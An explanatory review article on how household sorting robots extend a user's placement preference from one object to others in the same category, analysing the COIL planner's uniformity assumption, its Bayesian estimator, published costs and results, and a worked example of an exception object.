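# How robots extend a learned human preference to similar objects, and what they assume

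## Why a robot extends a preference from one object to another

Household robots that tidy, sort or put things away have to learn what their user wants, because the right place for an object depends on the person as well as the object. A robot putting away the contents of a kitchen must choose a receptacle for each object, such as a shelf, drawer or bin. General knowledge narrows the choice (hardly anyone keeps plates in the fridge) but rarely settles it. Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoAsk*, give the example of a user who says "put my cup back". The robot may recognise every cup on the table and still be unable to tell which one the user means, or where it belongs.

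The robot could ask about each object, but every question takes the user time and effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026), ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and compared its possible settings two at a time. Participants completed about 41 of the 153 comparisons in a full set before reaching a 30-minute limit, and they were severely fatigued. The questions concerned the robot's speed, its distance from the user and the frequency of its notifications, not where objects go. Comparing pairs is also unusually laborious, and the same people filled in a plain questionnaire in a little over four minutes. The study suggests that a list of questions can quickly grow too long, but it doesn't show that a single question about a mug would tire a user.

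The study by Hu and colleagues is closer to the kitchen case. Its 18 participants tidied objects in a simulated home and taught a robot in three ways: on their own initiative, by answering its questions after the task, or by answering them during the task. Some found the questions during the task disruptive, yet 11 of the 18 ranked that version first, and overall workload did not differ significantly between the three. People seem to tolerate questions about individual objects, at least for one session. However, fewer questions are not always easier to answer. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019) argue in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning* that a robot which picks its questions purely for what it will learn can make the teacher's job harder, and so get slower or less accurate answers.

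Guessing spares the user this effort but can put things in the wrong place. In *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects*, Abdo and colleagues (2015) showed people another person's half-finished arrangement and asked them to sort the remaining objects as that person would. Despite a lifetime of experience putting things away, the participants misplaced between a quarter and a third of the objects. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a robot that can leave an object unplaced when placing it would go against the user's preferences. This prevents some mistakes, but the object still has to be put somewhere.

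Many systems therefore take a middle course. They ask about a few objects and treat each answer as evidence about others.

### What one answer changes

The preference estimator is the part of the robot's software that stores and updates an estimate of what the user wants. For each object, it has a list of options called preference parameters. In the example below, these are bins A, B and C, but they could also be shelves or ways of grasping. The estimator's belief about an object gives each preference parameter a probability, and these probabilities add up to one. When the robot makes a preference request, the user picks the preferred option from the whole list, and the estimator updates its belief using Bayes' rule.

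The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about which option the user wants. For each option, it multiplies the prior, which is the option's probability before the user answers, by the likelihood, which is the probability that the user would give this answer if they wanted that option. It then rescales the products so that they add up to one. The result is the posterior, the robot's new belief.

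Suppose the robot asks which of three bins a red mug goes in, starting with a probability of 1/3 for each, and the user says "bin A". The estimator assumes that the user's answer is right 90% of the time (people misspeak, and microphones pick up speech imperfectly) and that the remaining 10% splits evenly between the two wrong bins.

| Bin | Prior | Likelihood of the answer "A" | Product | Posterior |
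|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.05 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.05 |

The posterior matches the likelihoods here only because the prior was flat. If the prior had been 0.6 for bin B and 0.2 for each of the others, the same answer would have raised bin A to about 0.82 and lowered bin B to about 0.14. With the flat prior, asking again and getting a second "bin A" raises that bin to about 0.99, provided that the user's mistakes are independent of each other.

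### From the red mug to the blue one

The calculation above updates the estimator's belief about only the red mug. If there is also a blue mug that nobody has asked about, the belief for that mug stays at 1/3 for each bin. Propagation is the extra step in which the estimator uses the answer about one object to update its beliefs about others. In the simplest form, the estimator multiplies the blue mug's prior by the same likelihoods, 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The blue mug's probability for bin A then also rises to 0.90, and the robot can put away both mugs after asking one question.

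It is easy to overlook how much this step adds. The figure of 0.90 described how often a user who wants the *red* mug in bin A says so. For the blue mug the estimator needs a different quantity, namely the probability of that same answer about the red mug given where the user wants the *blue* one. If X is the bin the user wants for the blue mug, and Y runs over the bins the user may want for the red mug, the quantity is:

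P(answer "A" | blue in X) = sum over Y of P(answer "A" | red in Y) × P(red in Y | blue in X)

The first factor on the right describes how reliably the user answers. The second describes how the user's wishes for the two mugs are related, which answers about the red mug alone cannot reveal. If the user always wants both mugs in the same bin, the second factor is 1 when X and Y are the same bin and 0 otherwise. The sum then gives 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, so it is correct to copy the red mug's update to the blue mug. If the wishes for the two mugs are unrelated, the sum is the same for every X, and each bin's probability for the blue mug should stay at one third.

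The number of answers a robot needs from a person depends on how widely it applies each one. An instance is one particular object, such as this red mug. Its type is mug. A category is a broader class, such as kitchen things, which also includes plates, whisks and bread knives. In a kitchen with 60 objects of 20 types, a robot needs 60 answers if it applies each answer to a single instance, 20 if it applies each answer to every object of the same type, and one if it applies that answer to the whole category.

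That last figure deserves suspicion, since it amounts to putting the bread knife wherever the mug went. Whether a category is a sensible unit for extending a preference depends on the preference parameters, which here are the receptacles. Most people probably would put the knife and the mug in the same box if the options were three large boxes for kitchen things, office things and toys, but almost nobody would keep them together if the options were the drawers and shelves of one kitchen.

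### Sharing across objects and sharing across people

"Generalising a preference" can mean extending it from one object to another or from one person to another. Propagation does the first, using what Anna said about where her red mug goes to infer where she wants her blue one. A robot can also do the second, using where other people put their red mugs to infer where Anna wants hers.

*Household navigation and manipulation for everyday object rearrangement tasks* (2023) takes the second approach. It uses a large collection of people's judgements about where objects belong, in which no user has rated every object, and fills the gaps with collaborative filtering, a technique also used to recommend films. The system assigns a short list of numbers to each user and to each possible placement of an object in a room and receptacle. It chooses the numbers so that combining a user's list with a placement's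 list reproduces the recorded ratings, then combines the lists in the same way to predict the missing ones. A user's own ratings determine that user's numbers, but the connection between one object and another comes from how other people rated placements of both.

Designers can also merge many people's preferences into one. For one of its tests, *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) adapts Housekeep, a dataset in which crowd workers marked the receptacles they found acceptable for each object. The workers often disagreed about the same object, and the adaptation treats their most frequent choice as the preference of a single artificial user, who keeps pans in the top cabinet. This is a reasonable way to build a consistent test, but it would be a much weaker guide to a real household, because a cook who cannot reach the top cabinet is not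 helped by other people's preference for it. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Responsible Personalisation* that robot behaviour built from population data tends to reflect an "average" user and can obscure differences between individuals.

Learning from other people and extending a preference across a category go wrong in different households. If a user keeps all the kitchen things in the garage, a robot that has learned only from other people's homes will put them in the wrong place. A robot that extends preferences across the category needs only one answer from that user to get the rest right, but it has trouble with a user whose habits are ordinary except for one mug kept on the desk.

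### Preferences and skills

The robot must also be able to pick the mug up. If a user has shown it how to grip the red mug by the handle and the same movement works on the blue one, the robot has transferred a skill rather than a preference. Whether the skill transfers depends on the shape of the handle and the width of the gripper, not on what the user wants.

*Efficient Learning of Object Placement with Intra-Category Transfer* (2024) presents a geometric method for transferring placements between objects of the same class. It describes the position and orientation of one object relative to another in coordinates that all members of a class share, and fits a probability distribution (a multivariate normal) to them. A robot can then use examples with one member of the class to guide its placement of another. Much of what it learns, such as how a cup stands on a saucer, would hold in anybody's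 home.

Gripping an object involves both skill and preference, because users can care how a robot holds their things. Closing the gripper on the rim of a mug takes skill, but the user may also prefer that the robot keep its fingers out of the mug. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) separates the two in a conveyor-belt test of COIL, a planning algorithm that decides when a robot should ask the user and when it should act. In the test, a robot arm sorting objects into bins reuses a skill within a type, such as mugs, but the preference estimator extends a preference across a category, such as kitchen things. A preference is therefore applied to a wider range of objects than a skill, and its failures are harder to notice. A mug slips if the grip does not fit, but a mug in the wrong bin can go unnoticed until its owner looks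 for it.

### The uniformity assumption

A robot that extends a preference across a category assumes that a person wants objects of the same category handled alike. This uniformity assumption is a factual claim that may be true or false of a given user, and it does not follow from Bayes' rule.

A robot cannot extend a preference from one object to another if its prior gives every complete description of what the user wants the same probability. This follows from a proof by the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* works through. Suppose a mug and a bowl can each go on the shelf or in the drawer. There are four complete descriptions of what the user might want, and each has a prior probability of 1/4. If the robot learns for certain that the mug goes on the shelf, two descriptions remain, one with the bowl on the shelf and one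 with the bowl in the drawer. They are equally likely, so the probability that the bowl goes on the shelf is 1/2, as it was before. Even after the robot learns that a hundred objects go on the shelf, the probability that the next one does is still 1/2.

Carnap's remedy was to assign a probability of 1/3 each to the possibilities that none, one or both of the objects belong on the shelf, and to divide the middle third equally between the two ways that exactly one can. "Both on the shelf" now has a probability of 1/3 and "mug on the shelf, bowl in the drawer" only 1/6, so learning that the mug goes on the shelf raises the bowl's probability of going there to 2/3. After N objects in a row have gone on the shelf, the probability that the next one will is (N + 1)/(N + 2). The answers and the updating rule are the same as before, but the new prior gives more weight to users who treat their objects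 alike.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* describes a broader view in which empirical assumptions enter an inference through the prior or the probability model around it. On this view, Bayesian updating works like a consistency rule that derives predictions from those assumptions and the observations together. The article connects this with David Hume's Uniformity Principle, roughly the supposition that the future will resemble the past. The robot's assumption is much narrower, covering one person and one class of objects, but it is also a premise that has to come from outside the inference.

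The assumption that a user treats members of a category alike can come from data as well as from the robot's designer. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, use the word overhypothesis for a constraint on the hypotheses that a learner considers. They argue that learning from examples is impossible without overhypotheses, that some must be innate, and that a model with several levels can learn the rest from data. A designer could therefore build the uniformity assumption into the robot's estimator, or have the estimator infer from a user's answers how similarly that user treats the members of a category. The second option is safer for unusual users, but the robot must ask about several objects in a category before it can extend a preference to others, and extending preferences was meant to avoid those questions.

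Category alone may not be enough to predict where a person wants an object. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four constructs behind people's arrangements: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Semantic coherence, the tendency to keep related things together, most resembles sorting by category. But if a mug stands by the kettle because its owner makes tea there every morning, it is there out of habit, and the owner's answer about it may be little help in placing the other mugs.

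## The COIL sorting robot: one answer updates every object of the same category

COIL (Cost-Optimal Interactive Learning) has the uniformity assumption built into its preference estimator. Vats and colleagues, who presented the system at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in June 2025, fixed the assumption in advance and explained why in an appendix. Based on a rough calculation from their published unit costs and the average number of questions in each experiment, the assumption seems to have contributed less to their results than the headline comparison suggests.

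In COIL's setting, a robot and a person have to put away a list of objects that arrive one at a time. At the start, the robot knows which objects are coming, but not where the user wants them or how to handle them. For each object, the robot can place it using a skill it has already learned, ask the user to teach it a skill by demonstration, make a preference request, or hand the object over to the user. After a preference request, the robot still has to decide who will put the object away.

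Every action has a cost, and so does every failure. COIL looks for the plan with the lowest total over the whole list.

| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| The robot places an object | 10 |
| The user answers a preference request | 20 |
| The user teaches a skill | 50, 100 or 200 |
| The user puts an object away | 80 (50 on the real conveyor) |
| A skill fails | 100 |
| The robot puts an object where the user does not want it | 100 |

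Vats and colleagues chose these numbers themselves and did not measure anyone's effort. But they cite earlier research that found demonstrations burden people more than preference questions do. The three effort values for a lesson represent an experienced teacher, someone who finds teaching somewhat harder than doing the job, and a novice.

### How the estimator shares an answer

When the user answers a preference request about an object, the estimator first updates its belief about that object using Bayes' rule, as in the red mug example. It then compares the object with every later object on the list and multiplies the probabilities of each one that passes a similarity test by the same likelihoods. It doesn't update earlier objects because they are already in their bins.

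If i is the object in the question, j is a later object that passes the test, and θ is a preference parameter such as "bin A", the second update is:

new belief about j (θ) ∝ old belief about j (θ) × P(answer about i | θ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The likelihood on the right describes an answer about object i, but the formula applies it to object j. As the calculation with the two mugs showed, this is correct only if the user always wants both objects in the same place.

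Vats and colleagues give the likelihoods for the simplest of their three experiments, a gridworld in which a simulated agent carries objects across a 17-by-17 grid to one of three locations. The location that the user names gets a likelihood of 1 and the others get 0. If an object started with equal probabilities for the three locations, one answer therefore raises the probability of the named location to 1, both for that object and for every later object that passes the similarity test. The red mug example allowed for a 10% chance that the user's answer was wrong, but this experiment assumes the answer is always right. A location with a probability of zero also stays at zero whatever the user says later, which matters if one of the objects is an exception.

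Unlike the estimator in that example, COIL gives each location a separate probability of suiting the user, so several locations could suit the same object. The planner rescales these probabilities when they must add up to one. With likelihoods of 1 and 0, the result is the same as in the example, because one location ends up certain and the rest are ruled out.

The effect of an answer then depends on which objects pass the test, and Vats and colleagues used a different test in each experiment. Besides the gridworld, they ran a simulated robot arm that packed groceries and household objects into four bins and a real arm that sorted objects from a conveyor into three boxes.

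| Experiment | A skill carries over to objects of | A preference carries over to objects of |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | the same type and colour | the same type and colour |
| Simulated arm | the same type | the same type |
| Real conveyor | the same type | the same category: office, kitchen or toys |

For both arms, a skill must also match the preference parameter from the lesson, so a robot that has learned to put mugs in one bin does not count as able to put them in another.

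In all three experiments, two objects either share an answer completely or not at all. The estimator calculates a distance between them and shares the answer if the distance is below 0.01, but the distance depends only on whether the objects match. An answer about a blue mug therefore cannot count as strong evidence about a red mug and weaker evidence about a bowl. (As printed, the definition sets the distance to 0 for objects that match "and 0 otherwise", which would make all objects similar. The second 0 is presumably a misprint.)

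Of the three tests, only the conveyor test applies the uniformity assumption to whole categories. Vats and colleagues justify this by assuming that "the human is likely to have similar preferences for objects of the same category", but they offer no data or earlier research in support. The update also assumes more than "likely" implies, because it copies the likelihoods from one object to another as if the two preferences always matched.

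The twelve objects on the conveyor were two bottles, two mugs, two rolls of tape, two toy blocks, a banana, a lemon, a can and a tin of Spam. Vats and colleagues don't say which category each object belonged to, but presumably the tape was in office, the blocks were in toys and the other eight objects were in kitchen. If so, one answer about a mug updates the robot's beliefs about the bottles, the fruit and the tinned food. As with the mug and the bread knife, this is plausible only because the choice is between three boxes.

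The rule is harder to interpret for grasps, which are also preference parameters on the conveyor. The robot could pick up a mug by the handle or the rim, and the user preferred one of the two. Vats and colleagues do not explain how an answer such as "by the handle" should change the robot's belief about how the user wants it to grasp a banana.

### When a question is worth asking

When COIL is unsure, it makes a preference request only if it expects the answer to lower the cost of the remaining plan by at least the cost of asking. It therefore needs a way to assign costs to plans.

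Vats and colleagues treat this as a facility location problem, a type of problem from operations research. In its usual form, a company pays to open each warehouse and to make each delivery, and must decide which warehouses to open to serve all its customers as cheaply as possible. In COIL, the objects are the customers and the robot's possible actions are the warehouses. A lesson is a warehouse that is expensive to open but can then serve many objects cheaply. Handing an object to the user is a warehouse that serves only that object. A skill the robot already has is a warehouse that costs nothing to open.

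The "delivery" cost of having the robot place an object includes the penalties it can expect:

10 + 100 × (1 − P(lesson works) × P(skill fits this object)) + 100 × (1 − belief in the chosen bin)

The similarity test for skills sets the probability that the skill fits to either 1 or 0. The preference estimator affects the plan through the last term. If the robot gives its best guess a probability of 1/3, the expected penalty for misplacing the object is about 67.

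Finding the cheapest combination takes too long on large problems, so COIL uses an approximation. It repeatedly opens the warehouse that offers the lowest cost per object for some group of unassigned objects. In theory, the resulting plan can cost up to three times as much as the best one, or more if the costs violate certain geometric conditions. In the experiments, its cost stayed close to that of the best plan, and COIL's speed advantage over an exact solver grew with the length of the list.

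To decide whether to make a preference request, COIL first finds the cost of the best plan given its current beliefs. For each possible answer, it then updates its beliefs about the current object and all similar ones, and solves the facility location problem again. It averages the resulting costs, weighted by the probability of each answer, and adds the cost of asking. If the total is no higher than the cost of the original plan, the robot asks.

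Suppose three mugs are coming and there are three possible bins. The robot has no skill for mugs and no information about which bin the user prefers. A lesson carries a penalty of 100 and is sure to work.

| Plan for the three mugs | Cost |
|---|---|
| The user puts them all away | 3 × 80 = 240 |
| The user teaches the skill and the robot guesses the bin | 100 + 3 × (10 + 67) ≈ 330 |
| The robot asks once and uses the answer for all three mugs | 20 + 100 + 3 × 10 = 150 |
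| The robot asks once and uses the answer for one mug only | 20 + 100 + 10 + 2 × (10 + 67) ≈ 283 |
| The robot asks about each mug separately | 3 × 20 + 100 + 3 × 10 = 190 |

If the estimator applies the answer to all three mugs, asking lowers the cost from 240 to 150, so COIL asks. Otherwise, the first answer isn't enough to make a lesson worthwhile, so COIL asks nothing and leaves all three mugs to the user. It misses the lower-cost plan of asking about each mug because it considers the effect of only one question at a time. In this example, propagation saves the user from repeated questions and is also the reason COIL asks at all.

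With likelihoods of 1 and 0, propagating a single answer reduces the expected penalty for misplacing any similar object to zero. Further questions about those objects cannot improve the plan, so COIL gains nothing by checking whether the user wants them handled alike.

### Results in simulation and on the conveyor

The main comparison was with a planner called C-ADL. Its core comes from *Synergistic Scheduling of Learning and Allocation of Tasks in Human-Robot Teams* (Vats, Kroemer and Likhachev, 2022), which describes a way to decide which tasks a robot should do, delegate or learn (ADL stands for act, delegate, learn). That planner ignores preferences, so Vats and colleagues added a rule for the comparison that makes the robot ask for the user's preference whenever its confidence in its best guess is below 0.8, even if the user will handle the object anyway. Of two other baselines, one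 chose actions for the information they would yield, and the other asked for help whenever the robot was unsure.

In the gridworld, each planner worked through 30 random sequences of 15 objects, drawn from nine combinations of type and colour. The simulated users had random preferences, and every lesson succeeded. The table gives averages per sequence.

| Price of a lesson | Planner | Lessons | Objects left to the user | Preference requests | Robot placements | Total cost |
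|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | COIL | 4.43 | 2.43 | 4.43 | 12.57 | 630.67 |
| 50 | C-ADL | 6.87 | 0 | 6.87 | 15.00 | 630.67 |
| 100 | COIL | 4.13 | 2.77 | 4.13 | 12.23 | 839.67 |
| 100 | C-ADL | 4.17 | 2.70 | 6.87 | 12.30 | 893.00 |
| 200 | COIL | 0.37 | 13.20 | 0.53 | 1.80 | 1158.00 |
| 200 | C-ADL | 2.33 | 6.37 | 6.87 | 8.63 | 1199.67 |

When lessons had a low cost, COIL and C-ADL behaved differently but had exactly the same total cost because of the costs assigned to each action. For an object that appears only once, a question (20), a lesson (50) and a robot placement (10) add up to 80, which is also the cost of leaving the object to the user.

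At the middle lesson cost, COIL's total cost was about 53 lower than C-ADL's, a statistically significant difference. The two planners taught and delegated almost the same amount, and nearly all of the saving came from COIL asking 2.7 fewer questions. C-ADL asked where the user wanted certain objects and then left the user to put those objects away. When the lesson cost was high, COIL's total cost was slightly lower on average, but not significantly. A user who ignored the robot and put away all 15 objects would have incurred a cost of 1,200, so neither planner helped a novice teacher much.

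The simulated arm handled ten sequences of 30 objects, drawn from seven types. Mugs were too wide for the gripper, so every attempt to teach the arm to handle them failed. COIL estimates how likely a lesson is to succeed. After a failure with one mug, it lowers that estimate for all mugs and starts leaving them to the user. Its average total penalty was 1,519, 1,722 or 2,099, depending on the penalty assigned to each lesson. The lowest totals among the competing methods were 1,705, 1,990 and 2,528. COIL made between 4 and 5.6 preference requests per sequence, and C-ADL made 6.4.

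Vats and colleagues tested the robot on a real conveyor with five sequences of 20 objects, drawn from a set of twelve. In each sequence, one of the twelve was five times as likely to appear as any other. A program trained beforehand on human demonstrations acted as the teacher, so these costs also come from the list of assigned values rather than from measurements of human users. In one sequence the robot failed to learn to grasp the white mug, possibly because its shiny surface confused the camera. Vats and colleagues report that sequence separately from the other four.

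| Runs | Planner | Lessons | Objects left to the user | Preference requests | Robot placements | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four ordinary runs (average) | COIL | 1 | 12.25 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 870 |
| Four ordinary runs (average) | C-ADL | 2 | 9.75 | 14 | 8.25 | 1,075 |
| One run with a failed lesson | COIL | 1 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1,280 |
| One run with a failed lesson | C-ADL | 6 | 10 | 16 | 4 | 2,320 |

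The difference in preference requests, 1.5 against 14, is the most striking figure in the study. COIL's total in the ordinary runs was also 19% lower than C-ADL's. (Vats and colleagues give savings of 23% for the conveyor and 12% to 20% for the simulated arm, but these figures match how much more the best competitor cost than COIL. Measured as reductions, the savings are 19% and 11% to 17%.)

A person sorting all 20 objects alone would have a cost of 1,000. In the ordinary runs, COIL lowered that cost by 13%, but C-ADL was worse than no robot. When the lesson failed, both were worse.

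### How far the experiments test the category rule

COIL misplaced no objects in the gridworld, which might seem to show that sharing answers is safe. Each misplaced object would have added a penalty of 100, and COIL's low totals include no such penalty. When each lesson adds 100, for instance, COIL's 4.13 lessons, 2.77 delegated objects, 4.13 requests and 12.23 robot placements account for its entire reported total of 839.67, apart from rounding. The same calculation reproduces the other two totals, 630.67 and 1,158.

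However, it would have been surprising to find one. The chart of these results is labelled "Placement Preferences on Object Type and Color", and the similarity test compares the same two attributes. The simulated users apparently wanted all objects of the same type and colour in the same place, so an answer about one object would always be right for the others. The gridworld therefore tests how well COIL plans when the sharing rule is true, but not how often the rule would be true of real people.

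The totals for the simulated arm are harder to interpret. Multiplying COIL's average counts by the unit costs gives 956, 1,309 and 1,719, each several hundred less than the reported total. Failed attempts to learn the mug skill probably explain much of the gap, since each failure adds a penalty of 100. But Vats and colleagues don't break the penalties down, so objects placed in the wrong bin could also account for some of it.

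The conveyor matters most because preferences spread across a category only there. The published results have no column for misplaced objects, but the totals again give a clue. COIL's lessons, delegated objects and robot placements add up to 19.5 objects instead of 20. If the average number of lessons was actually 1.5, the total is 20. If each lesson also included one robot placement, the cost is exactly 870. The same method gives 1,070 for C-ADL, against a reported 1,075. This reconstruction assumes that questions and robot placements had the same costs as in the simulations. If it is correct, neither planner was penalized for a misplaced object in the four ordinary runs.

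Again, this is little evidence of whether people treat all objects in a category the same way. Vats and colleagues do not describe how they assigned the hidden preferences. With three categories and three boxes, they may well have given each category its own box, which would make the assumption true by design.

A more basic problem is that the category rule had little opportunity to make a difference on the conveyor. The robot can use a preference about mugs to place a banana only if it knows how to pick up a banana, which takes a separate lesson. A question, a lesson and n robot placements cost 120 + 10n, while leaving n objects to the user costs 50n, so the robot only breaks even when a type appears three times. The frequent object would appear about six times in 20 draws and each of the others once or twice, so in most runs it made sense to teach the robot one type and leave the rest to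 the user.

The averages are consistent with this. COIL made 1.5 preference requests per run and received 1 lesson, or 1.5 on the reconstruction above. If answers about one type had often spared the user a question about another, there should have been fewer requests than lessons, but there were at least as many. Even when category sharing works, it saves only a question, which costs 20, and the type still needs a lesson, which costs 100.

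COIL probably asked few questions on the conveyor more because of its planner than because of the category rule. It left about 12 of the 20 objects to the user, so it had no reason to ask where those should go. Sharing answers only among objects of the same type, such as the two mugs, would have led to about the same number of questions.

C-ADL's 14 requests are more puzzling. If its estimator had applied each answer to every object in the same category, as COIL's did, it should have needed only about three requests, one per category. Even if it had applied each answer only to repeats of the same object, it should have needed about nine, because 20 draws from this mixture contain about nine different objects on average. C-ADL behaved as expected in the simulations. Its 6.87 requests in the gridworld match the average number of different objects in a sequence, so there it asked about each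 kind of object once.

The published description does not establish why the number was higher on the conveyor. C-ADL may have asked about the grasp and the bin separately, which would bring the expected number to about 12. Vats and colleagues may have used weaker likelihoods on the conveyor, so that the robot's confidence was still below 0.8 after one answer and it had to ask again. Or C-ADL may not have shared answers there and may have guessed well enough to skip some questions, though it is hard to see how it could have been confident without asking.

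The answer affects the main result. At 20 per question, reducing C-ADL's requests from 14 to 3 would lower its average total from 1,075 to about 855, slightly less than COIL's 870. With nine requests, its total would be about 975, still well above COIL's. These estimates assume that the rest of C-ADL's behaviour stayed the same, and a gap of 15 is not meaningful with only four runs. Still, COIL's advantage on the conveyor could come from better planning, from a difference in how the two systems shared answers, or from both.

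Vats and colleagues don't report an experiment that changes only COIL's sharing rule, such as a version that shares preferences by type on the conveyor or one that doesn't share them at all. They did run this kind of test for teaching failures, comparing COIL with a version that assumes every lesson will succeed to measure how much adapting helps. The example of the three mugs suggests that turning sharing off would make a large difference, while the conveyor figures suggest that narrowing it from category to type would make a small one.

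### Limitations and later work

Vats and colleagues acknowledge that COIL needs a list of the coming objects in advance. This is reasonable for a factory order but not for a household, where nobody can list next week's dirty dishes. COIL also uses that list to calculate whether a question is worthwhile, since the value of knowing where the mugs go depends on how many mugs there will be. In addition, COIL treats preferences as a fixed set of options that never change. If a user reorganised the kitchen halfway through the list, the estimator would still assign all its probability to the old arrangement.

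The COIL paper also warns that the robot's prior knowledge about which tasks are similar may be inaccurate, but its examples all concern skills. A different angle or lighting can make a grasp fail on an object that looked just like the last one. The paper doesn't raise the same concern about preferences, although the conveyor test for preferences is broader than the one for skills.

When a lesson fails, COIL revises its estimate of how likely future lessons are to succeed. But it has no estimate of how likely two objects in a category are to belong together, so no number of answers from the user can change how widely it shares them. COIL could in principle estimate this in a similar way, which would let it learn how uniform a user's preferences are, as in the approach of Kemp and colleagues.

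The project page from Vats and colleagues mentions no code release, so it is difficult to find out how C-ADL shared its beliefs or to run the missing comparison. The later work that cites COIL addresses the planning problem but does not change the category rule. *Deliberate Practice* (Vats, Harithas and colleagues, 2026) examines which skills a robot should practise by itself in limited time. In one of the simulated tests, the robot puts an object into one of three drawers, but the drawers have fixed rewards of 1, 2 and 4, and there is no user with preferences.

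That later paper does give an example relevant to COIL, which considers one question at a time. In the example, three skills each succeed 10% of the time and improve by ten percentage points with every practice session. One skill alone earns a reward of 1, and the other two together earn 4. A robot that always practises whichever skill will help most after one more session keeps choosing the first, even though 20 sessions would be enough to master the other two. COIL without propagation makes the same kind of mistake with the three mugs, where asking one question isn't worthwhile but asking three would be.

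In *Integrating Learning and Collaboration for Human-Robot Alignment*, Michelle Zhao (2026), who shares first authorship of the COIL paper with Vats, finds that a robot's uncertainty only partly matches people's judgements about when they need to intervene. Zhao argues for adjusting a robot's requests for help to people's preferences. This mismatch is a particular concern for a system that shares answers across categories. After one answer about a mug, COIL's estimator can be certain about the banana too, and the robot will not ask about it even if its owner would have wanted to be consulted.

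## What happens when one object in the category is an exception

Suppose a user keeps kitchen things in bin A, except for a blue mug that holds pens and belongs in bin B with the office things. The robot will receive eleven kitchen things, including the blue mug. A red mug arrives first, the robot asks where it goes, and the user says "bin A". The blue mug is among the ten objects still to come. The calculations for this made-up example are not experimental results, but they use COIL's penalties of 20 for a preference request and 100 for a misplaced object.

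The example combines the likelihoods of 1 and 0 from the gridworld with the category sharing from the conveyor. Vats and colleagues don't state the likelihoods for the conveyor. This case is the easiest to follow, and softer likelihoods have problems of their own.

After the user's answer about the red mug, the estimator gives bin A a probability of 1 for all eleven objects. Suppose the user then sees the blue mug coming and says, without being asked, that it goes in bin B.

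| Bin | Belief about the blue mug | Likelihood of the answer "B" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three products are zero, so the estimator cannot rescale them to add up to one. Depending on its code, a real robot might stop with an error or keep its old belief. Softer likelihoods for this second answer would not help. With 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, the products are 0.05, 0 and 0, so after rescaling bin A still has a probability of 1, despite the user's correction.

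Designers can avoid assigning zero probability to any model of the user's preferences. *Preference Construction* (2025) presents a method for learning what someone wants from their choices between pairs. It gives some probability to every possible model of that person's preferences, including models that conflict with some of the answers, so a biased answer cannot rule out the true model. In the kitchen example, though, the user's answer about the red mug was correct, and the mistake came from applying it to the blue one. The estimator still needs an estimate of how likely that step is to be wrong.

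### A mistake that prevents its own correction

COIL would probably never learn about bin B. The estimator is certain about bin A, so the predicted penalty for misplacing the blue mug is zero, and asking a question would add 20 to the plan's cost without reducing that penalty.

The competing planners in the COIL experiments would not ask the user either. Two of them ask only when their confidence is below 0.8, and the third looks for questions that reduce uncertainty, but no uncertainty remains. The tidying system in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* similarly uses a small model of the user's preferences to handle most cases and a language model to assist when the small model's output is uncertain. This is sensible for doubtful cases, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the small model makes with high confidence.

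So the robot puts the blue mug in bin A. Vats and colleagues count a penalty of 100 for a misplaced object when they score a run, but they describe no way for that penalty to change the robot's beliefs. In their paper, the robot updates its beliefs about preferences only after the user answers a preference request. The user has to notice that the mug for the pens is missing, find it among the kitchen things and move it back, and the robot learns nothing from this correction. If the same mug comes down the belt again, the robot puts it in bin A again. To prevent this, the user would have to take the mug off the belt before the robot reaches it, or get someone to reset the estimator.

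Psychologists have studied a similar pattern in people. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term "learning trap" for a false belief that persists despite extensive experience, because people's beliefs affect what they choose to do and therefore what they can learn. In one of their tasks, people decided whether to approach cartoon bees, and saw whether a bee was harmful only if they approached it. Harmfulness depended on two features together, but many people settled on a rule that used just one. They avoided the harmful bees but also many harmless ones, and never learned that those were harmless because they didn't approach them.

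"Kitchen things go in bin A" is also a rule based on one feature, while the user's real habit depends on two, what the object is and what it's for. But unlike a person who approaches a bee and learns at once what it does, COIL's robot acts on its mistaken belief and still gets no feedback. Its trap should be easier to escape. If the robot checked the bins later and treated a moved object as an answer, it would get the evidence it lacks, at least from users who bother to move things.

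### What a wrong placement costs

Copying an answer to the other objects can still be the better policy when some of them are exceptions. Let the exception rate, q, be the probability that another object in the category is an exception. Copying the answer to one more object carries an average penalty of 100 × q, while asking about it carries a penalty of 20. Copying therefore has the lower average penalty when q is below 0.2.

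The totals below cover the ten objects that follow the red mug. They leave out lessons and the robot's own placements, which are the same either way.

| Exception rate q | Ask once and copy | Ask about all eleven |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 120 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 220 | 220 |
| 0.3 | 320 | 220 |

At an exception rate of 10%, the robot misplaces one object in ten but burdens the user little more than half as much as a robot that asks about every object. A designer who accepts this trade-off could reasonably defend the category rule.

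The table covers a case where the first object, the red mug, is a typical kitchen item. If the blue mug had arrived first, the user would have said "bin B", and the robot would have put all ten others with the office items, at a cost of 1,020. COIL can't prevent this by asking about a typical object first, because it asks only about the current object.

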